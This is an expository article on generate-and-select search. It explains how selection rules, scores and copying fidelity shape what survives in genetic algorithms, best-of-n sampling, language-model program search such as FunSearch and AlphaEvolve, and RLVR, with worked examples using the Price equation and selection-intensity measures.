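# How selection criteria decide what survives in generate-and-select search

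## The parts of a generate-and-select loop

A generate-and-select loop produces candidates, scores them, keeps some and discards the rest. Many versions then build new candidates from those they kept. The candidates may be engineering designs, computer programs or answers to a mathematics question. Genetic algorithms work this way, and so do several methods for improving the output of language models. Some of these methods run while a model answers a question, and others run during training.

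Generate-and-select search suits problems where recognising a good solution is much easier than finding one. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe many problems in the mathematical sciences as "easy to evaluate" but "hard to solve". A short computation can check a proposed answer, but no fast procedure is known for producing the best one. A computer can therefore propose many candidates, most of them poor, and check each one.

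### Where the idea comes from

Animal breeders did this by hand when they chose which of their animals would reproduce. Darwin used the comparison to explain natural selection, which he and Alfred Wallace put forward in 1858. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, organisms vary, their descendants inherit some of the variation, and the struggle for existence takes the place of the breeder's choice.

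The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the same pattern to thinking in a 1960 article on "blind variation and selective retention". He proposed that people reach new ideas by producing trial thoughts without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do. *Universal Selection Theory* quotes his strongest claim, that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements", and concedes that some ways of stating the theory make it true by definition. Campbell held to the idea, and in a paper published after his death, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue that variation and selection is generally the best explanation for a system's fit to a criterion.

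Campbell did not base his theory of creativity on Darwin's work or even cite him, and by "blind" he did not mean random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits to having got both points wrong. Alexander Bain had published a similar account of creativity in 1855, before *On the Origin of Species*. Simonton now measures how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how readily the idea comes to mind, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. An idea is fully sighted only if all three equal 1. Applied to machines, this measure puts a language model's proposed change to a program somewhere in the middle, because the proposal is far from random but nobody knows how well the changed program will do until it runs.

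### The loop, and one run of it

The part that produces candidates is the generator. It may be a few lines of code that make random changes, or it may be a large language model. The evaluator gives each candidate a score; an evaluator that only accepts or rejects is a verifier. The selection rule turns scores into decisions about which candidates to keep or copy. The archive is the stored set from which the search draws its parents, the kept candidates that serve as raw material for new ones. In outline:

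```
archive = starting candidates, with their scores
repeat until time runs out:
    parents  = select(archive)               # selection rule
    children = generate(parents)             # generator
    scores   = evaluate(children)            # evaluator
    archive  = update(archive, children, scores)
return the best candidate found
```

Selection can act in two places in this loop. The `select` line picks parents, and the `update` line may delete candidates, so a candidate can stay in the archive for a long time without having a child.

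One small example task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 9 so that no three of them are evenly spaced. The set 1, 2, 4 is allowed, but 1, 5, 9 is not, because both gaps are 4. The evaluator rejects any set that contains an evenly spaced triple and otherwise returns the number of members. In this example, the search starts with five candidates.

| Candidate | Members | Score | Chance in a lottery with one ticket per point |
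|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 | 40% |
| B | 2, 4, 8 | 3 | 30% |
| C | 3, 7 | 2 | 20% |
| D | 3, 5, 7 | rejected | 0% |
| E | 6 | 1 | 10% |

A greedy rule keeps only the highest scorer, so A survives. The generator then makes four children, each by adding one new number to A. Every possible child fails: 3 completes 1, 2, 3; 6 completes 4, 5, 6; 7 completes 1, 4, 7; 8 completes 2, 5, 8; and 9 completes 1, 5, 9. The archive goes back to holding only A and stays there however long the search runs.

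Suppose the lottery, applied to the same five scores, picks B. The generator adds 1, 3, 6 and 9 to B separately. Adding 3 or 6 creates an evenly spaced triple, but 1, 2, 4, 8 and 2, 4, 8, 9 both pass with a score of 4. If the next draw picks 1, 2, 4, 8 and the generator adds 9, the search reaches 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, which scores 5, the highest possible score.

The lottery also has drawbacks. In 40% of draws it picks A and then gets just as stuck. When it picks B, it discards the best candidate found so far, though practical programs usually save a copy of that candidate. The dead end is also partly due to the generator. If the generator could also swap one number for another, it could replace the 5 in A with 8 to get 1, 2, 4, 8, and the search could continue.

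### What the designers want, the score, and the rule

The goal, the score and the selection rule in this example are easy to confuse. The designers' goal is a large set with no evenly spaced triple. The score is a computation that stands in for that goal. The rule determines how a candidate's score affects its survival or number of children. The two runs above had the same goal and the same scores, and differed only in the rule.

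The score can go wrong even if the other two parts don't change. Suppose the programmer forgets the check for triples and scores each set by its size alone. The set of all nine numbers is useless, but it now gets a score of 9 and wins under the greedy rule, and very probably under the lottery too once it turns up often enough. A candidate's true quality is how well it does what the designers wanted, whether or not anyone can measure that. A measurable score used in place of true quality is called a proxy, and some of the worst failures of these loops come from the gap between the two.

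### Four systems in the same scheme

In a genetic algorithm, the generator makes random changes to one parent (mutation) or combines pieces of two (crossover). The archive is the current population. Under a typical selection rule, candidates with higher scores have more offspring, which replace some or all of the older generation.

Best-of-n sampling is the shortest version of the loop. A language model produces n outputs for the same request, an evaluator scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The process stops after one round, so no output serves as a parent for new ones.

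Program search with a language model replaces random mutation with the model. The most relevant line of work here starts with FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023. Its candidates are short Python functions, and its generator is a language model with fixed weights. For each new attempt, FunSearch draws two programs from the archive, favouring high scorers, and puts them in the prompt in order of score, labelled version 0 and version 1. Below them it adds the header of an empty function labelled version 2, which the model fills in. The evaluator runs the result. FunSearch discards programs that crash, exceed their limits or give invalid output, and stores the others with their scores.

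One of FunSearch's tasks was to find large cap sets, a bigger problem related to the toy example above. A cap set is a collection of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each axis, such that no three points lie on a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote an evaluator that returns the size of the set if it is valid and nothing otherwise. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. Runs took on the order of a million samples from the model.

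*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch, a system that edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, where FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions, can optimize several scores at once, and can run a single evaluation for hours. It has the same basic structure as FunSearch, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) divides into a generator that mutates some of the better programs and an evaluator that the user typically provides. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* presents it as a tool for customers, who supply working code and the metrics they want to improve.

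A system from 2026 leaves that skeleton alone and changes the selection rule. Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, have a language model list the concepts that each program uses. They split the archive at a score threshold and estimate how common each combination of concepts is on either side. A program's chance of becoming a parent is then proportional to

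w = (probability of its concepts among high scorers) / (probability of its concepts among low scorers).

A program with a middling score can still be favoured as a parent if it uses the right ideas. Leleu and colleagues compare this rule with three simpler ones: drawing any program with equal chance, always taking the best, or drawing from the best five.

Liang, He and colleagues (2026) claim in *EvoMaestro* that all existing systems for evolving programs with language models share one loop of four stages: a stored population, parent selection, generation and evaluation. They also describe the loop as fully automatic in every system before their own. EvoMaestro lets a human expert ban a line of programs or merge two lines while the search runs, which makes the expert part of the selection rule.

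The fourth system, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), keeps no archive of candidates. A language model attempts a problem several times, and an automatic check marks each attempt. A training step then adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. The attempts can then be discarded. Only the change in what the model tends to generate survives the round, and without an archive, nobody can check afterwards which attempt was responsible for it.

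Some systems combine selection with training. Romera-Paredes and colleagues mention two earlier projects, one on programming puzzles and one on written explanations for answers, in which researchers filtered a model's outputs for correctness and then trained the model on those that passed. Leleu and colleagues describe ThetaEvolve as running an AlphaEvolve-style loop while training its language model by reinforcement learning, so it has both kinds of memory.

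### How the designers' wishes get in

A score has to measure the goal and also guide the search towards it, and an accurate measure of the goal can be a poor guide. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a program search system, to look for ways of multiplying matrices with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The obvious score is the number of multiplications, but many programs would tie on it, and selection can't favour one candidate over another when they all score the same. They therefore also scored each program on the fraction of random starting points from which it reached its best count, which is useful only for guiding the search.

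Some criteria are hard to write as a formula. Novikov and colleagues give the simplicity of a program as an example. AlphaEvolve lets the user have a separate language-model call grade such properties, and the grade is used alongside the other scores or to reject programs. FunSearch applies a similar criterion, brevity, in its selection rule. When it draws parents from programs with identical scores, it favors shorter ones, so this preference does not appear in its scoring function.

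Users find this stage hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed subject experts who worked with AlphaEvolve, and reports that they spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer it towards valid solutions. The experts often realized what they had failed to specify only after seeing early results.

### Selecting once and selecting repeatedly

Best-of-n selects once from a fixed pool, so its result can be no better than the best candidate in that pool. More draws help, but the number needed depends on the generator. In the toy task, there are 512 possible sets of numbers, counting the empty one, and four of them reach the maximum score of 5. A generator that includes or excludes each number by a coin toss therefore has a 1 in 128 chance of producing a best set on each draw. The chance of having at least one in the pool is about 4% with five draws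 and first passes 50% with 89.

A loop that builds on its survivors can need far fewer candidates. Suppose a solution needs ten separate improvements, and the generator finds each one once in five tries on average. If all ten have to appear together in a single candidate, their probabilities multiply, and the average wait is 5^10, or about 9.8 million candidates. If the loop can keep each improvement when it appears and look for the next one from there, the waiting times add, and the average is 10 × 5 = 50 candidates.

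That saving depends on every improvement raising the score. If only the finished solution scores above zero, a candidate with nine of the ten improvements scores the same as one with none, and the loop has to find all ten at once. This is why Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best with "rich" scoring rather than a bare pass or fail. They consider theorem proving outside its scope for now because it is unclear how to score a partial proof. They contrast it with MAX-SAT, a logic puzzle where the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible and the score is the number satisfied so far.

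Repeated selection also makes later candidates depend on earlier decisions. When best-of-n wrongly discards a good answer, the mistake affects only that request. A loop also loses the candidates that might have descended from the discarded one, as happened with B under the greedy rule, and descendants of the survivors take their place. FunSearch does this by design. It divides its archive into separate groups of programs, and every four hours it empties the half of the groups whose best programs score lowest. It then restarts each emptied group from a single copy of a top program in one of the surviving groups.

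## How selection and copying change the mix of candidates

The average length of the programs in a search can rise because the selection rule picked longer programs as parents, or because the generator added lines to the parents it received. The Price equation separates these two effects for any numerical trait, such as length or running time. A yes-or-no trait can count as 1 or 0, so its mean is the share of candidates that have it. George Price published the equation in the early 1970s. The geneticist Alan Robertson had independently found the selection part in 1966 through work on dairy farming, as LaGatta (2022) recounts in *The Mathematics of Evolution*.

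### The Price equation

Fitness here means the number of copies a candidate leaves in the next round, including itself if it stays in the population. Fitness is not the same as the score, although high scorers leave more copies under most selection rules.

Suppose there are N candidates. Each has a trait value z and leaves w copies, and those copies differ from it by Δz on average. Let E stand for the average over the N candidates. The next round then contains N × E(w) candidates, and their trait values add up to N × E(w(z + Δz)). Dividing the total by the number gives

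new mean of z = [E(wz) + E(wΔz)] / E(w).

Now subtract the old mean, E(z), and multiply through by E(w):

E(w) × (change in mean z) = E(wz) − E(w)E(z) + E(wΔz).

The first two terms on the right are the definition of a covariance, which is positive when candidates with a high z tend to leave more copies. So

E(w) × (change in mean z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, attributes the equation's first term to selection. The second term covers everything else, which in a generate-and-select loop is mostly the changes the generator makes to candidates as it copies them.

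Take four programs, and suppose that the generator cuts 30 lines from every program it copies.

| Program | Length in lines | Copies left | Length of each copy after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | none |
| Q | 100 | 1 | 70 |
| R | 200 | 1 | 170 |
| S | 200 | 2 | 170 |

The mean length at the start is 150, and each program leaves one copy on average. The covariance is (0 × 100 + 1 × 100 + 1 × 200 + 2 × 200)/4 − 150 = 25, so perfect copying would raise the mean length to 175. The cut contributes −30, which brings the mean down to 145. The programs got shorter even though selection favoured long ones, and anyone who compared only the two means would wrongly conclude that selection favoured short ones.

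Real searches make the accounting slightly more complicated. In FunSearch, for example, each child has two parents, so Frank's version of the equation credits each parent with a fraction of the child. Some candidates have no parent, such as when a model writes a program from scratch. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a separate term for these candidates.

### Traits that spread without raising the score

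A positive covariance shows that long programs left more copies, but not that length was the reason. Suppose the selection rule gave each program in the table one copy for every test it passed, and the four programs passed 0, 1, 1 and 2 tests. That rule doesn't depend on length, but the covariance is still 25 and selection still raises the mean length to 175, because the long programs happen to pass more tests.

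Biologists call it hitchhiking when a trait spreads because it occurs in the same candidates as another trait that selection favours. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a matching distinction between "selection of" and "selection for", using a child's toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. If all the smallest balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom, which is selection of green balls but selection for small size.

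The Price equation can accommodate the distinction once someone supplies a second trait. Frank writes fitness as a regression on two traits, the one of interest (z) and another (y):

w = b₁z + b₂y + error.

The selection term then becomes

Cov(w, z) = b₁Var(z) + b₂Cov(y, z).

The first part is the direct effect of z, and the second is the effect of its association with y. If y is the number of tests passed, b₁ is 0 and b₂ is 1 in the example, so the whole increase of 25 lines comes from the association.

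Hitchhiking happens easily in program search because a generator that edits a program usually keeps most of the file. Variable names, comments and unused functions are copied along with whatever made the program score well. Crossover can separate them from the useful code. Once every candidate has the useful trait, the covariance between the hitchhiker and the score falls to zero and the hitchhiker stops spreading, but nothing removes it.

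The regression can't separate the effects of two traits that always occur together, and it can attribute to z an effect that comes from a trait nobody recorded. For programs, a better test is to delete the suspect lines and run the evaluator again.

### How faithful the copying has to be

A favoured trait can also vanish if copying loses it faster than selection spreads it. The break-even point is easy to work out for a two-candidate tournament, which draws two candidates at random and copies the better one. Let p be the share of candidates with the trait. Assume the population is large, a candidate with the trait always beats one without it, and copying never adds the trait to a candidate that lacked it.

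The winner lacks the trait only if both candidates in the draw lack it, which happens with probability (1 − p)². Selection therefore raises the share from p to 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². If each copy keeps the trait with probability f, the share in the next round is

p′ = f(2p − p²).

While the trait is rare, p² is negligible, so its share multiplies by about 2f each round. The trait spreads only if f is above one half. The share then settles at 2 − 1/f, where p′ equals p.

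| Chance that a copy keeps the trait | Share of candidates that end up with it |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | 0% |
| 60% | 33% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 99% | 99% |

When copying preserves the trait 60% of the time, selection raises the trait's share from a third to five ninths in each round, and copying then loses two fifths of that, returning the share to a third. Two thirds of the population still lack the trait, even though candidates with it win every contest against candidates without it. When copying preserves the trait 40% of the time, its share falls to about 10% after five rounds, even if every candidate starts with it.

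Manfred Eigen found such a limit in 1971, in a model of self-copying molecules. Above a critical mutation rate, called the error threshold, the population ends up completely random, while below it the population keeps a positive fraction of the fittest sequence, surrounded by a cloud of close mutants that Eigen and his co-workers called a quasispecies. Cerf (2018) summarises the result in *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection*.

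Eigen's model assumes an infinite population. Cerf proves a related result for genetic algorithms with finite populations, in which the selection rule looks only at how candidates rank. The candidates are strings of ℓ bits, mutation flips each bit with probability p_M, and crossover happens with probability p_C. Everything then depends on

π = σ(1 − p_C)(1 − p_M)^ℓ,

where σ measures how strongly the rule favours the top candidate. In a tournament of t candidates, σ equals t. Roughly speaking, π is the average number of intact offspring that the best candidate leaves. If π is below 1, a single superior string very probably disappears within a number of generations that grows only with the logarithm of the population size. If π is above 1, it has a fixed chance of taking over a sizeable part of the population, however large that population is.

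For a two-candidate tournament without crossover, the condition is (1 − p_M)^ℓ > 1/2. This is the same threshold as before, with f now meaning the chance that a whole string survives copying. The mutation rate must therefore stay below about 0.7% per bit for a string of 100 bits, and below about a tenth of that for 1,000 bits. A tournament of four raises the limit for 100 bits to about 1.4%. Cerf advises keeping π only slightly above 1, because lower mutation and crossover rates slow the exploration of new strings. He also warns that the results hold in a mathematical limit and may not carry over to real problems.

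The threshold matters most when children replace their parents. A search can avoid it by always carrying the best candidate over unchanged, which is called elitism. FunSearch's archive gives similar protection, because a bad edit wastes a sample but doesn't erase the parent.

When children replace parents, unreliable copying can reverse the ranking of two candidates. Suppose a fast program leaves 3 copies per round but has 100 lines that must all stay intact, and a slower one leaves 2 copies but has only 20 such lines. With an error rate of 0.1% per line, the fast program leaves 2.7 working copies on average and the slow one just under 2. At 1%, the fast program leaves 1.1 and the slow one 1.6. The slow program leaves more working copies once the error rate exceeds about 0.5%.

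At high mutation rates, selection can favor organisms that copy themselves more slowly but are harmed less by mutations. Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this in 2001 with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer. They evolved 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors, with a mutation rate four times higher in one member of each pair. In 12 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower organism won in all 12 once the rate was high enough. They called the effect "survival of the flattest" because the winners were on lower but flatter fitness peaks, where a typical mutation did less damage.

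### Language models as copiers

Random mutation damages a trait without pushing its replacement far in any particular direction, whereas a language model's edits can pull candidates towards the kind of output the model already tends to produce. The theory for this comes from research on iterated learning, a model of how languages pass between generations in which each learner sees only what the previous learner produced. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed learners who combine this evidence with a prior, meaning their expectations before seeing it. They proved that what the chain passes on comes to follow the learners' prior, whatever the first learner started with.

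Evidence about the original style gets lost as learners copy one another. Suppose every learner in a chain initially expects programs to use loops with probability 80% and recursion with probability 20%. Each learner sees one example from its predecessor, which matches the predecessor's style 90% of the time. It then updates its expectations by Bayes' rule and samples its own style from the updated probabilities. If the chain starts with recursion, the probability that a learner uses loops is 37% after one step, 57% after two and 77% after five, and it levels off at 80%. More reliable examples only slow this down. If they match 99% of the time, the probability after five steps is 21%, but it still levels off at 80%.

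The chain includes no selection, because every output goes on to the next learner. In the Price equation, the covariance term is therefore zero and the copying term accounts for all of the change. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* makes the same link to evolutionary theory, with the learners' biases in place of mutation.

People behave much as the theory predicts. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which chains of people learned a relation between two quantities from their predecessors' answers. The chains converged on a straight rising line within one to four generations, whatever relation they began with.

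Whether language models fit the theory is less clear. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) relies on the convergence result to estimate a model's prior by running such chains. But the result assumes that learners share the same updated probabilities and sample from them, as *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) explains. A learner might always choose the most probable option instead. In the case above, if the examples are only 70% reliable, loops remain the likelier style whatever the learner sees. Every learner then picks loops, even though each starts with only an 80% expectation of them. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes how cultural transmission can amplify weak biases in this way.

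In most experiments on text, repeated rewriting drifts towards certain properties or wordings. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites, using models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a line that predicts each property's value at the end of the chain from its value at the start. A flat line means that the starting value no longer matters. The pull towards a common value was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger under loose instructions, such as to continue a text, than under strict ones, such as to rephrase it. According to *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated paraphrasing settles into a small set of recurring texts.

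In the study closest to program search, *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection. They had language models edit a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit. The programs were written in a tiny purpose-built language and controlled an agent on a grid. The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct skeletons, the structures that remain after blanking out details such as "left" or "right". As a baseline, they ran a standard operator that replaces part of the program with a random fragment.

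The baseline visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons per chain. Across 50 prompts and three starting programs, the median chain from the main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, visited about 10 skeletons. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs. The wording of the prompt made an enormous difference:

| Instruction or operator | Distinct programs in 300 edits | Distinct skeletons |
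|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| Random operator | about 270 | 143 |

The variety of programs also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on reached 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more structural variety than the random operator produced.

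This is good evidence that a language model can be a strongly biased copier, but weaker evidence that it must be. The comparison with the random operator is somewhat unfair to the models, because that operator can replace a large part of a program in one step, while many prompts called for a small change. The comparison between models used one chain per prompt, and none of the seven models was a 2026 flagship. Gurkan and colleagues also looked only at the form of the programs, so some near-duplicates may have behaved differently.

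They leave open how far selection can overcome the pull, but a simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose selection adds S lines to the mean length in every round, and the generator then moves each program a fraction k of the way towards its usual length, m. The mean stops changing at

m + S(1 − k)/k.

With m = 120, S = 25 and k = 0.2, program length settles at 220 lines. Halving k to 0.1 raises that to 345, while doubling S to 50 raises it only to 320. On these assumptions, weakening the generator's pull (k) increases length more than strengthening selection (S) by the same factor. Without selection, S is zero and the programs drift to 120 lines, much as in iterated learning.

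The chains of rewritten text leave open how well useful content survives. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) points out that earlier studies of language-model chains did not check how well task knowledge was passed on against known rules.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the survival of content directly, though for documents in general. The study gave 19 models pairs of opposite editing tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging it again, so a perfect editor would restore the original. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81% on similarity to the original, and the average model had lost about half the content. Letting four of the models use tools such as code execution made the results slightly worse.

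Early fidelity predicted later fidelity poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT 5 had fallen to 48% and Kimi K2.5 to 64%.

The losses depended heavily on the material. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept the document essentially intact, which is reassuring for searches over Python programs. Plans and written instructions are likely to suffer more damage. These percentages can't be used directly in the tournament formula, because they measure how much of a document survives, and a copy that keeps 95% of the text may still have lost the one line that made it good. The formula requires the chance that one particular trait survives.

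### What the equation leaves open

The Price equation predicts very little because it holds for any two populations with a known line of descent. After the round in the first example, the four programs have 70, 170, 170 and 170 lines. The equation doesn't determine how many copies each program will leave or how the generator will alter those copies, so it can't predict the next change in mean length on its own. The tournament calculation could run over many rounds only because it assumed the same rule and the same copying fidelity in each.

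Critics including Martin Nowak and Matthijs van Veelen have called the equation a tautology. Frank reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to Johan Cruyff's advice that winning at football means scoring one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology and notes that he used the word himself in 1995. He thinks the equation is valuable because it separates selection from other causes of change and reveals connections between problems. The two sides seem to disagree more about whether people mistake the equation for a model than about the mathematics. If a search records every parent and child, both terms can be calculated from the log, which makes the equation at least a practical accounting tool.

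Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends this accounting to machine learning. He writes one step of change as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here θ is the list of average trait values or, for a neural network, its weights. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each value in θ, and the metric M rescales the step. The bias b covers changes that do not come directly from f, and ξ is random noise with an average of zero.

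For a single trait in a population, f is the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait, and M is the variance of the trait. In the first example, multiplying the slope of 0.01 copies per line by the variance of 2,500 gives the selection effect of 25 lines. The bias is the generator's cut of 30 lines.

With only one set of weights, there is no population to average over, so the slope becomes an ordinary gradient and other measures of scale or curvature replace the variance. Frank fits several standard training methods into this scheme. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, uses the force. Momentum methods add a bias that carries over part of previous steps, and the Adam optimizer also adapts the metric. RLVR belongs to this single-set case because it updates one set of weights.

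Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis, so it can't predict which training method will work best. It does show that selection can't change a trait when every candidate has the same value of it, because the variance is zero. However strongly the score would reward a change, the generator must first produce some variation.

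## Selection rules and how strongly they favour the best

The same set of scores can lead to very different chances of survival under different selection rules. For four candidates with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, the table gives each one's chance of becoming the parent in a single draw. The last column shows how the top candidate's chance changes if every score rises by 100.

| Rule | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Top candidate, scores 101 to 104 |
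|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Linear ranking, steepest version | 0% | 17% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Truncation, top half | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tournament of two | 6% | 19% | 31% | 44% | 44% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 3% | 9% | 24% | 64% | 64% |

### The standard rules

Fitness-proportionate selection gives each candidate a chance of being selected equal to its score divided by the sum of all the scores. According to Stillwell (2001), it was the only selection rule used in genetic algorithms for about 15 years, partly because it seemed intuitively right. Its weakness is that the chances depend on where the scale starts. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Adding 100 to each score keeps the gaps the same but changes the chances to 24.6%, 24.9%, 25.1% and 25.4%, which is close to picking at random.

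The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* list two related problems. A candidate that scores far above the rest can take over very quickly, and late in a run, when all the scores are similar, the selection pressure fades. One fix subtracts the worst recent score from every score, so scores of 101 to 104 become 0 to 3. Another, sigma scaling, subtracts the mean minus two standard deviations and sets any negative result to zero. Sigma scaling gives the best of the four candidates a 42% chance with either set of scores.

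Ranking rules discard the scores once they have put the candidates in order. In linear ranking, a candidate with rank r, counting from 0 for the worst to N − 1 for the best, can expect

2 − β + 2(β − 1) × r/(N − 1)

copies per round. The designer sets β, the expected number of copies of the best candidate, between 1 and 2. Exponential ranking instead gives each candidate a fixed fraction c of the chance of the one ranked just above it.

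Truncation selection, which plant breeders use, keeps the best part of the population, such as the top half, and gives each member of it an equal chance of becoming a parent.

Tournament selection draws t candidates at random and copies the best of them. The k-th worst of N candidates wins if all t entrants rank k or lower and at least one of them is the k-th, so its chance is

[k^t − (k − 1)^t] / N^t.

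Best-of-n sampling is a single tournament of size n. A tournament between two different candidates gives each candidate in the population exactly the same chance of selection as linear ranking with β = 2. Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, extend this equivalence to tournaments that the better candidate wins only with probability p, which correspond to β = 2p. They suggest that the best reason to use tournaments may be that they are easy to run in parallel, since each one uses only the scores of its own entrants.

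Boltzmann selection makes a candidate's chance of being selected proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. This is the softmax function that language models use to choose their next word. A high temperature makes the chances nearly equal, and a low one makes the top scorer almost certain to be selected. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels, but multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10. Rank-based rules, including truncation and tournaments, are unaffected by either change. But they ignore the size of a lead, so a candidate far ahead of the rest gets no more copies than one that is barely ahead.

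Elitism, or carrying the best candidate over unchanged, works with any of these rules. Without it, a search can easily lose its best candidate. With a population of 100 and 100 two-candidate tournaments per round, the best candidate is never drawn in about 13% of rounds. A standard genetic algorithm has no general guarantee of converging to the best possible candidate, but adding elitism guarantees it if mutation can eventually produce any candidate. Convergence may still take impractically long.

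### Measuring the strength of a rule

Selection intensity is the rise in the mean score caused by one round of selection, measured in standard deviations of the score. If scores are normally distributed, the intensity of a tournament of t candidates is the expected maximum of t draws from a standard normal distribution. For two candidates, this is 1/√π, or about 0.56. Miller and Goldberg base their model of tournament pressure on this kind of calculation in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*. For truncation, the intensity is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share kept, which gives 0.80 for the top half.

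Suppose the scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Two-candidate tournaments then raise the mean among the selected parents by 5.6 points, and keeping the top half raises it by 8. Under proportionate selection, each candidate's expected number of copies is its score divided by the mean, so by the Price equation the mean rises by the variance divided by the mean, 100/60, or only 1.7 points. Boltzmann selection on normal scores raises the mean by the variance divided by the temperature, which is 10 points at a temperature of 10.

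A second measure is takeover time. Rudolph defines it as the expected number of rounds until copies of the best candidate fill the population, starting from a single copy and with selection alone at work. In two-candidate tournaments with perfect copying, each round squares the share of the population that lacks the best candidate's traits. Starting from one among 100, the best candidate's share after t rounds is

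1 − 0.99^(2^t).

If one of 100 candidates is the best and selection uses tournaments of two, copies of that candidate are expected to make up 2% of the population after one round, 27% after five, 72% after seven and 99.4% after nine. By the tenth round, the expected number of other candidates left is well below one. Goldberg and Deb approximate the takeover time for n candidates and tournaments of size s as (ln n + ln ln n)/ln s, which gives 8.8 rounds in this case. Their simulations with 256 candidates closely matched the underlying equations.

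Proportionate selection is far slower. If the scores of n candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb put its takeover time at about n ln n − 1 rounds, or 460 rounds for 100 candidates. The early rounds remove the poor candidates, but the last competitors score 0.99 or 0.98 against the best candidate's 1, so copies of the best candidate increase by only about 1% per round relative to copies of the next best.

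Deleting candidates can add more selection pressure than choosing parents. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, a genetic algorithm that makes one child at a time and replaces the worst candidate with it. Even if every candidate is equally likely to become a parent, the best one's share grows by a factor of about 2.7 for every n births in a population of n. When parents are chosen by the steepest linear ranking, the factor is 7.4, compared with 2 for two-candidate tournaments. Goldberg and Deb argue that this pressure explains both Genitor's reported success and its need for large or multiple populations, but they did not run the controlled comparison that would settle it.

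The last measure is loss of diversity, which Blickle and Thiele (1996) defined as the proportion of candidates that the rule does not select in a round. Their formulas are

- tournament of size t: t^(−1/(t−1)) − t^(−t/(t−1))
- truncation to a share K: 1 − K
- linear ranking: (β − 1)/4.

For a tournament of two, the first formula gives 25%. Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*, simulated the process and found an actual loss of about 43%. The formulas in effect assume that every candidate gets its expected number of copies. But when draws are independent, a candidate whose expected number is one has a 37% chance of getting none. Averaging the chance of getting no copies over all ranks gives (1 − e⁻²)/2, or 43%, for two-candidate tournaments in a large population. For truncation, the corrected loss is 1 − K + K × e^(−1/K).

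| Rule | Selection intensity | Score variance left | Rounds to fill 99 of 100 places | Loss per round, Blickle and Thiele | Loss per round, Motoki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 100% | no steady takeover | 0% | 37% |
| Tournament of 2 | 0.56 | 68% | 9 | 25% | 43% |
| Tournament of 5 | 1.16 | 45% | 4 | 53% | 61% |
| Tournament of 10 | 1.54 | 34% | 3 | 70% | 73% |
| Top half | 0.80 | 36% | 7 | 50% | 57% |
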